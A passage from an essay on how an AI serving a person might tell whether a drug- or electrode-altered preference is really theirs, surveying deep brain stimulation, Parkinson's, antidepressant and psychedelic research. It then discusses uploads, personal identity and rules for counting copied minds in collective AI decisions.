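Doctors and psychologists have spent years trying to determine whether an electrode or a drug has changed what a person wants. Their results are useful to an AI like Rosa's, but they also show that the signs of a foreign preference can easily conflict.

### A taste for Johnny Cash

*A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation* (Mantione, Figee and Denys, 2014) describes a Dutch patient, referred to as Mr B., who had suffered from obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) for 46 years. In December 2006, surgeons implanted electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, a part of the brain involved in reward. Within six months, his score on a standard OCD severity scale fell from 33 (extremely severe) to 8 (mild).

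Mr B. had never cared much about music, but for decades he had liked the Rolling Stones, the Beatles and Dutch-language songs. About half a year after the operation, he happened to hear Johnny Cash's "Ring of Fire" on the radio and found it deeply moving. He bought all of Cash's CDs and DVDs, listened to almost nothing else for years, and walked up and down the room feeling like the hero of a film. But whenever his stimulators ran down, he went back to his old favourites without noticing that he was ignoring Cash.

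This is strong evidence that the taste depended on the stimulation, but weaker evidence that the current produced the taste directly. Mantione and colleagues suggest that Cash may simply have suited the confident man Mr B. had become, and his confidence depended on the stimulation too. The radio also played a part, since he might have become devoted to another singer if he had heard one that day.

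The same man is called Adrian in *Becoming more oneself?* (de Haan, Rietveld and colleagues, 2017). He believes he is now the person he would have been if OCD had not started when he was 13, and he recognises some of his father's habits in his new behaviour. His wife is glad that he suffers less, but feels "This is not the man I married". He talks to strangers in shops, misses signs that he is annoying people, and tells friends about the latest research on brain stimulation without asking about their lives. The couple tried other settings, but his compulsions returned immediately.

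If Adrian's AI asked him and his wife whether his new sociability was really his, they would give different answers. The AI could not rely on what Adrian was like before the illness to answer the question, because he was twelve then.

### Eighteen patients on who they had become

Adrian was one of 18 patients with OCD whom de Haan and colleagues interviewed between 6 and 91 months after surgery. Thirteen said they had become more themselves, four said they had not changed as people, and one said she had become less herself. The researchers deliberately chose people with varied experiences, and therapists sometimes recommended patients who were unusual or especially articulate, so these numbers are not rates for patients in general.

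The woman who felt less herself overall had developed a short temper. For a time she also wanted sex constantly, but the desire felt as if it belonged to someone standing next to her. After her therapist adjusted the settings, she felt like herself again in that respect. Some patients who felt more themselves overall still found a particular change alien, such as a stronger libido or greater assertiveness. Nine patients thought their new assertiveness expressed who they were, while three felt that it didn't fit them.

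The changes patients considered their own were not always the ones they liked. A woman whom de Haan and colleagues call Janet had lost friends because she now spoke her mind, and she disliked having become less interested in other people. She wondered whether this was still her, but on balance she thought it was, and that OCD had made her adapt too much to others. An AI that decided whether Janet's new attitudes were her own by asking only if she liked them would have misunderstood her.

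Twelve of the patients had thought about how to tell which changes were their own. Nine compared themselves with how they had been before the illness. Several relied on people who had known them for years, such as an older sister who recognised the mischievous boy she had grown up with. One patient, Adrian, looked for resemblances to his father, and another went by how good the new behaviour felt.

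Patients treated for depression give similar reports. *Personal and relational changes following deep brain stimulation for treatment-resistant depression* (2023) describes interviews with six patients and five caregivers before surgery and nine months after stimulation began. Patients who benefited felt reconnected with the person they had been before the illness, though still far from the person they wanted to be. This distinction is useful to an AI because it means some patients can distinguish becoming more like themselves from becoming more like their ideal.

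### How common personality change is

Adrian's case has attracted attention partly because it is striking. In 2018 Frédéric Gilbert and colleagues argued that ethicists had inflated a "bubble" of concern about personality change after brain stimulation. In *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018) report that only 12.5 percent of first-hand studies gave significant evidence of a link between stimulation and changes in personality, identity, autonomy or the sense of self. None of the eight studies that investigated the question had a control group.

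Wilt, Merner and colleagues (2021), in *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?*, also found very little evidence that stimulation changes lasting traits, such as extraversion or neuroticism (a tendency to feel negative emotions). They found somewhat more consistent evidence that patients made progress towards their own goals at work, at leisure and with other people. But they found only one randomised trial, and most studies were too small to detect anything except strong effects.

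An average can also hide changes in opposite directions. Ineichen, Baumann-Vogel and Christen (2016) cite a study in which personality traits improved in 35 percent of patients and worsened in another 35 percent. A different study by the same researchers found no change in traits.

The answer also depends on whom researchers ask. *Deep Brain Stimulation*, a review of the psychological evidence by Sremic, Krsek and Baticic (2025), cites a study in which 22 percent of Parkinson's patients and 44 percent of their caregivers noticed changes in mood or personality. Standard rating scales missed some of these changes. De Haan and colleagues mention a study of 40 Parkinson's patients whose relatives found them less thoughtful and more impulsive three months after surgery, although the patients reported no such change.

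Sremic and colleagues conclude that the evidence is still very limited. Medication often changes after surgery, and patients who suddenly feel well may struggle to rebuild their lives. *Pragmatism and the Importance of Interdisciplinary Teams in Investigating Personality Changes* emphasises that Parkinson's disease can itself alter mood and personality. In *Parkinson's Disease and Deep Brain Stimulation Have an Impact on My Life* (2021), a few patients and caregivers described irritability, euphoria or selfishness, which sometimes disappeared within months and sometimes lasted.

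Switching the stimulator on and off often fails to show what changed a patient's personality, as Pugh and colleagues explain. If his personality changed under stimulation while his symptoms stayed the same, the stimulation would probably be changing his personality directly. If only his symptoms improved, relief alone would not be enough to change his personality. But often both change when the device goes on and change back when it goes off, so the new personality could come from the current or from feeling better. To separate these causes, researchers would need a comparison group who had improved just as much by other means, but patients usually receive stimulation because other means have failed.

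Pugh and colleagues think a change's importance to the patient matters more than whether the current caused it directly. That is probably right for a doctor deciding whether to adjust a device, since Adrian's marriage is under strain in either case. But an AI that discounts foreign preferences needs to know the cause, because it has to distinguish a man who goes out every night because he no longer fears germs, and can now do what he already wanted, from a man whose electrode has given him a new craving for casinos.

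An AI also should not assume that every change is a mild version of mania. Pugh (2020), in *Clarifying the Normative Significance of 'Personality Changes' Following Deep Brain Stimulation*, reports Bluhm and colleagues' view that extreme cases raise different kinds of concern from the adjustments most patients make. On their view, a designer who studied only the Dutch manic patient would learn little about how to serve Janet.

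### Gambling on Parkinson's drugs

The evidence is much better for dopamine agonists, the class of Parkinson's drugs that includes the one the Swiss businessman took. The DOMINION study, published in 2010, examined 3,090 Parkinson's patients at 46 centres in the United States and Canada. It found that 13.6 percent had at least one of four problems: compulsive gambling (5.0 percent), buying (5.7 percent), sexual behaviour (3.5 percent) or binge eating (4.3 percent). The rate was 17.1 percent among patients taking an agonist and 6.9 percent among those not taking one.

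DOMINION examined each patient once, so it could not show how many would eventually develop a compulsion. *Longitudinal analysis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease* (Corvol, 2018) followed 411 patients for up to five years, and specialists interviewed them every year. Among the 306 who had no such disorder at the start, an estimated 46.1 percent developed one within five years. The figure was 51.5 percent for those who had ever taken an agonist and 12.4 percent for those who never had. Higher doses and longer treatment both raised the risk.

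These rates let an AI estimate how likely it is that the drug caused a patient's gambling. Suppose, for simplicity, that without the drug, people who take agonists would develop compulsions as often as people who don't. On the DOMINION figures, about 7 of every 17 affected patients on the drug would have had a compulsion anyway, so the drug accounts for roughly 60 percent of cases, compared with about 76 percent on Corvol's figures. Either estimate is a good reason to warn the patient and call his doctor, but there is still a sizeable chance that his gambling has another cause.

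Corvol found that the compulsions gradually went away after patients stopped taking agonists. *Prognosis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease* reports on 78 patients with compulsions and 71 without, followed for an average of 4.4 years. At the end, 53.8 percent of the first group still had compulsions, but this does not necessarily contradict Corvol's finding, because doctors had considered withdrawing the agonist in only 19.2 percent of that group. Changing treatment can also cause harm: 21.8 percent of the patients with compulsions found it harder to start moving after an adjustment. Varandas Rodrigues and Pereira (2026), in *Impulse control disorder in Parkinson's disease*, still describe agonists as one of the pillars of treatment.

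A European survey, *The Parkinson's Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, also found that most compulsive behaviours were more common among people taking agonists than among those who had stopped. It recorded current behaviour and did not follow anyone through withdrawal, so it supports Corvol's finding only indirectly. Together, the studies suggest that these desires usually fade without the drug, but slowly. An AI that checked after only a weekend without the drug would often wrongly conclude that the desire to gamble was the patient's own.

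### Antidepressants

Antidepressants are harder to assess because depression itself affects how people describe their personalities. Tony Tang and colleagues dealt with this by comparing paroxetine, an SSRI, with a placebo. According to Psychiatric News' *SSRIs Produce Positive Changes in Two Personality Traits*, 180 patients with major depression took one or the other for eight weeks. The placebo group's depression fell three-quarters as much as the drug group's, but their neuroticism and extraversion hardly changed. If relief from depression had caused the drug group's personality changes, the placebo group's personalities should have changed much more than they did.

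NIMH's *effects on personality may be mechanism of antidepressant effectiveness* concludes that antidepressants may relieve depression by directly changing personality, or may act on a third factor that affects both. *Specific Pharmacological Effects of Paroxetine Comprise Psychological but Not Somatic Symptoms* (2016) supports a separate effect on personality, because paroxetine reduced neuroticism more than placebo did even after the researchers accounted for changes in psychological symptoms.

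*Effect of Chronic Escitalopram versus Placebo on Personality Traits* describes a trial in which healthy close relatives of people with depression took either a placebo or a related drug, escitalopram. This trial, by contrast, found no major direct effect on neuroticism. These relatives were not very neurotic to begin with, so the drug had little to reduce. None of these comparisons shows whether a trait returns to its old level when the patient stops taking the drug.

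Changing a person's traits also doesn't necessarily change their preferences. A woman who becomes less neurotic may want the same career as before and finally apply for it. *Losing Meaning* (Leuenberger, 2021) discusses a more direct case of changed preferences, that of Sam, a patient of the psychiatrist Peter Kramer. Prozac relieved Sam's depression but also took away his rough edges and his interest in pornographic videos, which he felt as a loss. The style he had defended for years now seemed to him part of an illness.

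Sam's case complicates the idea that an AI should tell people where their preferences came from and then see whether they still accept them, because his reaction would partly depend on which explanation he heard. Leuenberger argues that a biochemical explanation can strip an interest of its personal meaning, even when a person's reasons and history could also explain it. Sam might have disowned his old tastes if told they were symptoms, or his new ones if told they were side effects.

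### Psychedelics and appetite drugs

Psilocybin, the active ingredient of magic mushrooms, leaves the body within about a day, but its effects on personality may last. *Effects of psilocybin therapy on personality structure* (2018) reports that patients with treatment-resistant depression were less neurotic, more extraverted and more open to experience three months after treatment. All of them knew they were getting the drug, and the study had no comparison group, so their hopes for the treatment and their recovery from depression may explain part of the change.

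*Personality change in a trial of psilocybin therapy v. escitalopram treatment* (2023) reports that patients in both groups became more open and less neurotic, impulsive and disagreeable. Only the psilocybin group became less introverted. The overlap suggests that much of the change accompanies recovery from depression, whichever drug a patient takes.

Psychedelics may change beliefs as well. In 2021 Christopher Timmermann and colleagues published a large online survey of people before and after they used psychedelics. Afterwards, respondents were less inclined to think that reality is purely physical and more inclined to think that consciousness exists throughout nature. These shifts lasted at least six months. They were related to how impressionable people had been beforehand and how emotionally close they felt to others during the experience, so it is hard to say how much of the change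 came from the drug, the people around them or the experience itself. Because the new beliefs outlasted the drug, an AI that waited only for the drug to wear off before accepting them would accept all of them the next day.

Drugs for obesity raise the opposite difficulty. Semaglutide imitates a gut hormone and reduces appetite, and many users say it quiets "food noise", constant thoughts about eating. It may affect other desires too. In a trial published in 2025, Christian Hendershot and colleagues gave 48 adults with alcohol use disorder low doses of semaglutide or a placebo for nine weeks. Those on the drug reported less craving and drank less when researchers offered them alcohol in a laboratory, but they did not drink on fewer days at home.

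The effect on appetite seems to depend on continuing treatment. Within a year of stopping semaglutide, people in an earlier trial regained about two-thirds of the weight they had lost. Hunger can also return during treatment. In 2025 researchers at the University of Pennsylvania reported on a patient who had electrodes in her nucleus accumbens and was taking a similar drug, tirzepatide. Her preoccupation with food vanished for some months and then came back, along with the associated pattern of brain activity.

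A preference can depend on a drug and still be a person's own. A woman taking semaglutide may want a small lunch because of the drug, but if she took it because she had wanted for twenty years to stop thinking about food, her AI should help her order that lunch.

### Judges who see their own values in others

Psychologists have studied how people judge such cases, and their findings cast doubt on whether an AI could learn to recognise authentic preferences from many of these judgements.

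In *Value Judgments and the True Self* (2014), George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe asked people about characters whose behaviour had changed. Participants were more likely to say that a character's true self had emerged when the change was morally good than when it was bad. A second experiment included changes that liberals and conservatives disagree about, and participants tended to see the true self in whichever behaviour matched their own values.

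A third experiment tested whether people simply associate the true self with feelings and treat beliefs as more superficial. In one version, a character named Mark believed homosexuality was wrong but was attracted to men. In another, he believed it was acceptable but had negative feelings about it. In both versions, participants' own values affected whether they saw his beliefs or his feelings as his true self, so they were not simply favoring feelings over beliefs.

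In five experiments published in 2014, Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols found that people thought changing someone's moral traits would alter who they were more than changing their memory, perception or other abilities would. In 2015 Strohminger and Nichols surveyed 248 relatives of people with neurodegenerative diseases. Relatives were most likely to feel that a patient had become a different person when the patient's moral character had changed, and memory loss had much less effect.

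In a 2017 review, Strohminger, Knobe and Newman concluded that the true self, as people ordinarily conceive of it, is too subjective and too hard to verify to be a scientific concept. One possible reply is that authenticity is partly a moral idea, so people should use their values to judge it. Nyholm and O'Neill make a similar proposal, which is to favour the self whose values people commonly recognise as reasonable. But an AI that used this idea would need to admit that it was judging a preference's merits, and not claim to have discovered whose preference it was.

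The effect on a trained AI is easy to illustrate. Suppose a drug makes some patients more religious and others less so, and a company asks 100 people whether each change reveals the patient's true self. Seventy of the judges are secular and thirty are religious. Each says yes 80 percent of the time to a change they approve of and 30 percent of the time to one they don't:

| Change under the drug | Secular judges saying yes | Religious judges saying yes | Total |
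|---|---|---|---|
| Less religious | 56 | 9 | 65 |
| More religious | 21 | 24 | 45 |

An AI that learned from the majority would follow the patients who had lost their faith and discount those who had found it, although the same drug had caused both changes. If seventy judges were religious, it would do the reverse. In both cases the AI would take a side on religion without anyone having told it to.

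Developers could give the AI pairs of cases that differ only in the direction of the change. If its verdict on whether the new preference is the patient's own flips, it is relying on values and not on evidence about the patient. Recruiting a more varied group of judges would help with religion and politics, but not with values that nearly all the judges share. For example, most people would probably say that a drug that made a cruel man kind had freed his true self, and that a drug that made a kind man cruel had corrupted him. An AI can refuse to help with cruelty without pretending to know that the man is kind underneath.

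This research also casts doubt on some of the medical evidence. In *Phenomenological Changes Associated with Deep Brain Stimulation for Obsessive Compulsive Disorder* (2023), carers said that successful treatment let patients be their "true self". They may have been right, but people tend to say this about any change they welcome. Janet's testimony is more persuasive because she recognised herself in a change she did not welcome.

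### Where each sign fails

An AI that can't rely on general judgements of authenticity can still look for particular signs that a preference has been altered. One is that the preference disappears when treatment stops. This test worked for the woman with the unwanted libido, but a preference can also disappear because an illness has come back. If someone loses interest in museums whenever his compulsions return, that interest is not a side effect of the treatment. A preference can also outlast treatment without being the person's own, as the businessman's generosity did for five months after his last dose. And the test can be cruel, since it would bring back Adrian's compulsions.

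Asking whether the person endorses the preference both with the device on and with it off is more informative. If Ruth repeatedly expresses the same wish in both states, it probably does not depend on her stimulator. If her answers differ, the AI learns only that the device may matter. Neither state is a neutral standard for judging the other, and one of them may impair her judgement. Pugh and colleagues point out that patients can make this comparison less often with stimulation than with drugs. Someone on tablets often decides whether to take the next one as the last is wearing off, whereas a stimulator keeps running until somebody turns it down, so the patient usually judges the treatment while under its influence.

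Relatives can notice what patients miss, as they did with impulsiveness after surgery. But a husband or wife may have met the patient only after the illness began, and may have their own reasons to prefer the patient as they were before the change. The friends Janet lost had been used to someone who always helped and never complained. Like people in general, relatives also tend to see a person's true self in behaviour they approve of, and Strohminger and Nichols's survey suggests that a moral change will alarm them more than any other. They are therefore quick to notice when a patient seems more selfish, but poor at judging whether the patient has actually become more assertive.

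The remaining sign is how well a preference fits the person's past values. It can show that a careful saver's sudden passion for roulette needs explaining. It is least useful for people whose illness began in childhood, since their past values formed around the illness. Adrian told de Haan and colleagues that he had arranged his habits and even his choice of friends to cope with OCD. An AI that judged his new wishes by those past choices would be using his illness as the standard. The sign also counts against people who change their minds for good reasons late in life, unless the AI looks for older values that could have led to the change, as Pugh, Maslen and Savulescu recommend.

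When several signs agree, the AI can be more confident, but less so than if the signs were fully independent. The opinion of a patient's wife and a record of his past values may both come from her memory of the same twenty years. The patient's answers with the device on and off are more independent, provided he doesn't remember and repeat what he said last time.

### The Dutch patient's wishes

Each sign can be tried on the patient who had to choose between lucidity in bed and mania on a ward. Suppose that under stimulation he wants to put his savings into a friend's casino and to go dancing every Friday. The following details are invented, because the published case does not record such wishes:

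| | Investing in the casino | Dancing on Fridays |
|---|---|---|
| Without stimulation | The wish disappears | The wish disappears |
| When asked while lucid | "Don't let me do it" | "I would if I could walk" |
| His sister's view | He never gambled | He always loved to dance |
| His past values | He was careful with money | He danced every week until he fell ill |

Switching off the stimulator makes both wishes disappear, but for different reasons. He loses the grandiose ideas that made the casino attractive. He also can't get out of bed, so he may have stopped wanting to dance only because he no longer can. If his AI relied on reversibility alone, it would treat a wish he had held for most of his life as a product of the device. The other signs distinguish the two wishes, so the AI has good reason to block the casino investment and arrange the dancing, with a nurse if necessary.

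He chose the ward while the stimulation was off, so the current did not produce that choice. But he was severely disabled at the time, and dread of staying in bed may have outweighed everything else he cared about. Few people would call that dread foreign to him. The signs give no reason to set his choice aside, but they don't support Kraemer's suggestion that he felt more authentic when manic either. To learn whether he did, someone would have had to ask him in both states, as de Haan and colleagues asked their patients about themselves, and then decide how much to believe what he said while manic.

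Newer devices could make even that comparison difficult. Sremic and colleagues discuss stimulators that let patients control the current themselves, and warn that this man might have felt an irresistible urge to turn his up. His AI would then hear from him almost only while he was manic, and the choices he made in that state would prolong it. During a lucid period, the AI could ask him to set an upper limit on the current that he cannot raise while manic.

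The AI needs stronger evidence that a wish is his own when acting on it could do serious or lasting harm. If it wrongly blocks a large investment, he can usually make it later, but if it wrongly permits one, he may lose his savings. With small, reversible wishes, the greater risk is that the AI will interrogate him about harmless pleasures. For example, the AI could play Johnny Cash records for him even if the current gave him a sudden passion for them.

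## Uploads, copies and who inherits a person's say

An AI can assume that the Dutch patient's wishes with the stimulator on and his wishes with it off belong to the same man, but it can't assume that an upload is the same person as the original. Suppose that after Anna's body dies, her upload tells her AI to sell her house. The upload remembers buying the house and gives the kind of reasons Anna used to give. Whether the AI should sell depends partly on whether the upload is Anna.

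### Four views of survival

In *Mind Uploading* (2014), an excerpt from a 2010 paper, the philosopher David Chalmers distinguishes whether an upload would be conscious from whether it would be the same person. Answering yes to the first question doesn't settle the second. Chalmers imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule and has the same conscious states, and points out that if someone killed him and spared the twin, he would still be dead.

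Chalmers asks what would happen to a person's consciousness if engineers replaced her neurons one at a time with devices that did exactly the same job. It is hard to believe that replacing one particular neuron would make her consciousness vanish. If it faded gradually, she might lose all colour from her experience while behaving normally and insisting that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds it more plausible that her consciousness would remain throughout. The argument assumes that a device can reproduce everything relevant that a neuron does.

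Philosophers disagree more evenly about identity:

- **Biological views.** A person survives only if her brain or living body does, so Anna is dead.
- **Psychological views.** A person survives if her memories and other mental states continue in the right way, each helping to cause later ones. The upload may be Anna.
- **Closest-continuer views.** A person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to her, within certain limits. The upload may be Anna, but only because her body is gone.
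- **Pattern views.** A person is something like a novel, which can exist in many printed copies. The upload is another copy of Anna.

Goldwater argues in *Uploads, Faxes, and You* that a person can be uploaded only if minds are abstract objects, as the pattern view holds. The leading theories of identity treat a mind as a particular concrete thing, so Goldwater thinks they rule out uploading, and that Chalmers cannot defend it without giving up the assumption that minds are concrete.

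Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, in which 34 percent favoured a psychological view of personal identity and 17 percent a biological one. The philosophers also answered a question about a machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds a duplicate from new matter elsewhere, but none about uploading. Thirty-eight percent thought the traveller would survive and 31 percent thought the traveller would die. In a broader 2020 survey, which counted answers differently, 35 percent chose survival and 40 percent death. An AI would probably have to answer Anna's upload before philosophers agreed.

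### One percent a month

Chalmers's best-known argument for survival concerns a man called Dave. Engineers replace 1 percent of his brain with a silicon circuit that works in the same way, and they replace another 1 percent every month. After 100 months, none of the original brain is left. If Dave₀ is Dave before the process and Daveₙ is the person after n months, the argument runs:

1. For every n from 0 to 99, Daveₙ₊₁ is the same person as Daveₙ.
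2. If that is true at every step, Dave₁₀₀ is the same person as Dave₀.
3. So Dave₁₀₀ is Dave.

The second premise holds because if a is identical to b and b is identical to c, then a is identical to c. Anyone who denies the first premise has to say in which month Dave died. The engineers could also work in smaller steps, down to single neurons. The critic would then have to say that losing one neuron can kill a person, even though neurons die in everyone's brain all the time.

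A critic can reply that many small steps often add up to a large difference, and that survival might come in degrees, so that each Dave survives almost completely as the next one but only slightly as Dave₁₀₀. Chalmers answers that the body also replaces the matter in an ordinary brain over the years, and few people think this is slowly killing them.

Anna's brain was not replaced in stages, so the argument needs a further step to apply to her. Chalmers imagines speeding up the process from years to hours, then to minutes and seconds, and finally replacing the whole brain at once. He sees no obvious point at which Dave would stop surviving. But a critic can hold that Dave survives because of the intermediate stages. A ship remains the same ship if its owners replace one plank at a time, whereas a new ship built to the same plan is arguably a second ship. Chalmers considers this the critic's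 best reply. He is reasonably confident that people could survive gradual uploading, but would hesitate before letting anyone destroy his brain to make an upload.

This gives an AI a reason to treat the two procedures differently. An AI that served Dave throughout the 100 months would have no good moment to stop taking his instructions. Anna's AI took instructions from her until she died and later from a computer, so it could have stopped at her death.

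### Two people who remember being Dave

If scanning Dave's brain leaves it unharmed, both the original and the upload are candidates for being Dave. Chalmers calls them BioDave and DigiDave. Most people would say that BioDave is Dave and keeps his friends and possessions. But if DigiDave isn't Dave while BioDave is alive, it is unclear why destroying BioDave's body would make DigiDave Dave. Closest-continuer views accept that DigiDave could become Dave because someone shot BioDave in the next room, even though nothing about DigiDave had changed.

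Derek Parfit discussed a similar case in 1971, which Merricks (1997) quotes in *Fission and Personal Identity Over Time*. Surgeons put each half of Parfit's brain into a different body. Parfit saw three possibilities: he doesn't survive, he survives as one of the two people, or he survives as both. He rejected all three and denied that every question about identity must have a true answer.

In his later work, Parfit argued that identity is not what matters in survival. Dave can't be identical to two different people, but both of them can be related to him in the way that makes ordinary survival worth having. Someone who accepts this can look forward to being copied without deciding which copy they will be. Chalmers thinks this view is the best reply to the argument that uploading is death.

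But it doesn't settle what an AI should do with Dave's flat. If what matters holds equally between Dave and both of his successors, the successors seem to have equally good claims to a single flat.

A reader of Wei Dai's story about copying, discussed below, suggested that people agree on rules before making their first copy. Dave, who is copied in the story, would have a reason to choose fair rules because he wouldn't yet know which copy he would become. Another reader asked what would happen if one copy had a sudden change of heart and no longer accepted the rules. An AI could still enforce an agreement about the flat, since both copies remember making it. An agreement to merge again after a year would be harder to defend, because the copy who now objected would lose his separate mind.

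### What still depends on who the upload is

If Anna's upload is conscious and has moral status, it has some claims whichever view of personal identity is correct. A newborn child has moral claims without having been anyone before. Likewise, the upload doesn't need to prove that it was once Anna when it asks an AI not to switch it off, or wants to be heard when the town plans its power supply.

Its claims over Anna's affairs are different:

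- **Her will.** If the upload is Anna, she hasn't died, and her heirs must wait. If it is someone new, the house belongs to them, and the upload owns nothing.
- **Her promises.** Anna promised to repay her brother. If the upload is someone new, he can claim only against her estate. If a friend made a promise to Anna, the upload can release him only if it is Anna.
- **Her advance instructions.** Anna told her AI never to sell the house without a month's delay. If the upload is Anna, it can withdraw the instruction. Otherwise a stranger is asking the AI to ignore a dead woman's orders.

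Anna could have prevented much of this trouble by leaving everything to her upload in a will. The upload would then own the house whether it counted as Anna or as her heir. The law could also set rules for people who leave no instructions. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) point out that we already hold people responsible for what they did long ago. Two recent copies of a digital mind may have more in common than a woman of seventy has with herself at twenty, and Bostrom and Shulman suggest that closely related copies might share rights and responsibilities in a similar way, for example over intellectual property.

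Until such rules exist, Anna's AI could do what a cautious executor would. It could keep up the payments on the house and let the upload use her money for its own electricity, but refuse to sell anything irreplaceable until a court decided who owned it.

### A trillion copies of Dr. Evil

A single upload adds at most one claim to a say in what an AI does, but copying can multiply those claims. In Wei Dai's short story *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit* (2010), set in 2045, a research institute is a week away from starting an AI that will follow humanity's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) and weigh everyone equally. Its rival, Dr. Evil, can't build an AI in time but knows how to upload people, so he decides to upload himself and make a trillion copies.

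He has enough storage for only a few hundred uploads. A trillion identical files would compress to little more than the size of one, but the AI might count identical copies as a single person. So he gives each copy a unique experience before adding it to the archive. The copies still share nearly all their information, so the compressed archive just fits.

If the AI gives every mind an equal vote, the share left for eight billion other people is

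8 billion ÷ (1,000 billion + 8 billion) ≈ 0.8 percent.

Dr. Evil has the other 99.2 percent. He would have had half the vote with just eight billion copies.

Some readers thought Dr. Evil's plan to copy himself would defeat itself, because each copy would want to rule the world and would have a trillion rivals. That rivalry would stop him if he cared about being in charge personally, but not if he only wanted the world arranged in a certain way, whoever arranged it. Other readers hoped that an idealised Dr. Evil would be a nice person, but then everyone else's future would depend on how much one man's character improved.

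The writer Scott Alexander suggested that the AI commit in advance to deleting the copies of anyone who copied themselves to gain influence, so that nobody would try it. Wei Dai asked by what standard the commitment would be an improvement. If the copies already exist when the AI adds up everyone's wishes, they make up 99 percent of the total, and they don't want to be deleted. Alexander conceded that the AI could deter only later attempts. A rule against using copies to gain influence therefore has to be in place before the AI starts adding up wishes.

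A rule for counting copies also can't depend on detecting bad intent. One reader imagined a scientist who innocently splits into a trillion copies to test a trillion hypotheses, intending to merge or discard them afterwards. If the AI counted people's preferences while those copies existed, she would accidentally control the future.

Theories of identity do not settle the rule either. On a biological view, the copies are not Dr. Evil, but if they are conscious, they seem to be a trillion new people, each with a claim to a vote. On a pattern view, they seem more like one person in a trillion places, who might deserve one vote. So the biological view, which gives Anna's upload the weakest claim to her house, may give Dr. Evil's copies the strongest claim to separate votes. Shulman and Bostrom think it may be unclear whether a nearly exact copy is a new person or another instance of the old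 one.

### One share for each original

In *3. Uploading*, RogerDearnaley proposes allocating one vote to each original biological individual. If Anna's body dies, her upload inherits her vote. If she survives the scan, she, the upload and any further copies share one vote, and they need a rule for dividing it or assigning it to one of them. If Dr. Evil made a trillion copies of himself, he and the copies would together have the influence of one person in eight billion.

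Shulman and Bostrom's suggestion is similar, but they would have the creator of the copies share his voting power with them. The two versions differ if someone makes copies without permission. Suppose a thief steals Anna's scan and makes 999 copies of her upload. If the copies share the original person's vote, Anna's own upload is left with a thousandth of it, so the thief can easily silence her. If they share the creator's vote, the thief's vote is divided instead and Anna keeps all of hers. A designer should therefore take the copies' votes out of their creator's share, at least when the person copied did not agree.

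### Weighing minds by experience, running time or likeness

A reader posting as Blueberry considered weighting people by their hours of distinct experience. Someone who has lived 300,000 hours, or about 34 years, would count as one person, and a copy with one hour of its own would count as 1/300,000 of a person. Dr. Evil's trillion copies would count as about 3.3 million people, or 0.04 percent of the total. Ten trillion such copies would have only about 0.4 percent, though Blueberry worried that they would outweigh humanity.

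The rule also fails because enough copies could soon match everyone else's total hours of life. If everyone else has lived 300,000 hours on average, their total is 2,400 trillion hours. A trillion copies could match that by living 2,400 hours each, which is 100 days. On hardware that ran them a thousand times faster than a human brain, they would need less than two and a half hours. Dr. Evil's computers are too slow for this, but someone else's might be fast enough.

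Another reader proposed weighting minds by how much computation they will do in future, so files that stay in an archive would count for nothing. If Dr. Evil could keep 300 uploads running at normal speed, his trillion copies would together count as 300 people, however often they took turns. But a company with enough hardware to run eight billion uploads would have as much say as the human race. The reader admitted that people with more computing power would have an advantage, though a smaller one than under equal votes. The rule would also give a dying woman almost no say, because she has little time left.

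A different approach is to give a mind less weight the more it resembles minds the AI has already counted, so that all the Dr. Evils together get slightly more than one vote. One reader compared this to an election with one vote per party, in which a fringe group would have nearly as much influence as the Democrats. Another warned that people with very unusual minds would count heavily, while Judaism, Christianity and Islam might each count as one person.

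Blueberry's version of this idea can be calculated exactly. If several minds have the same goal, the first counts fully, the second for a tenth, the third for a hundredth, and so on. However many there are, their total weight can't exceed

1 + 1/10 + 1/100 + … = 10/9, or about 1.11.

That stops Dr. Evil, but it would also let two people who wanted war for different reasons outweigh a billion who wanted peace.

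### Closing the list

The AI could instead fix its list of people as of a time before anyone could make copies, such as the year 2000. Dr. Evil would get one share, and he couldn't gain by killing his opponents if their recorded wishes still counted. But one reader asked why 2000 would be fairer than 1900, since some groups grew faster than others in between. The same reader asked why Dr. Evil's way of increasing his numbers was less legitimate than theirs. Another replied that Dr. Evil makes copies specifically to gain influence. A third pointed out that nobody adds votes for the descendants the Carthaginians might have had if Rome hadn't destroyed their city. Anyone who accepts that mass killing can change who gets counted has to explain why mass copying can't.

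A fixed date also becomes less fair as time passes. Eighty years later, the AI would mostly be following the preferences of people who had died, and nearly everybody alive would have no share of their own.

Blueberry's strictest proposal was to start with biological adults who had no mental illness, were not duplicates, and had not been conceived by IVF or born with edited genes. This group could then decide whom to add. Another reader called the idea terrible because it would admit people with random mutations but exclude those whose genes someone had chosen intelligently, the very people the reader wanted in charge. NancyLebovitz, another participant, objected that it excluded people who weren't noticeably different from others, and that writing such a distinction into something so important would encourage prejudice.

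Blueberry answered that the exclusion was a temporary precaution. The first group could easily add a few people left out by mistake, but ten trillion fraudulent voters, once admitted, could never be voted out. That is a good reason to be slow to admit mass-produced copies, but a poor one to exclude people conceived by IVF, who are few, had no part in any plot, and would have to depend on everyone else's goodwill to be let in.

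Wei Dai also considered counting every possible human mind instead of the existing ones. The AI's designer would have to define "human", perhaps as any mind close enough to a typical example. Whoever picked the example could decide the result. If the designer used the average of all existing minds as the example, a trillion copies of Dr. Evil would move it towards him.

### Twins, separated copies and merged minds

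Each rule also affects people who are not trying to cheat. Suppose Anna had two uploads made at 34, just before her body died, and they have lived apart for another 34 years. The table shows how many ordinary shares they would have between them, compared with a pair of identical twins and with two unrelated people who merge into one mind:

| Rule | Dr. Evil's share | Identical twins | Anna's two uploads | Two people who merge |
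|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal vote for every mind | 99.2% | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| One share per original | 1 in 8 billion | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Distinct experience | 0.04% | About 2 | 1.5 | About 2, if they keep both sets of memories |
| Running time | 0.000004% | 2 | 2 | 1, at normal speed |
| Likeness | Slightly over one vote | Between 1 and 2 | Between 1 and 2, rising as they diverge | About 1 |
| Fixed date | 1 in 8 billion | 2, if born in time | 1, for Anna as she was | 2, for the people they were |
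| No technological origins | 1 in 8 billion | 2, unless conceived by IVF | None at first | None at first |

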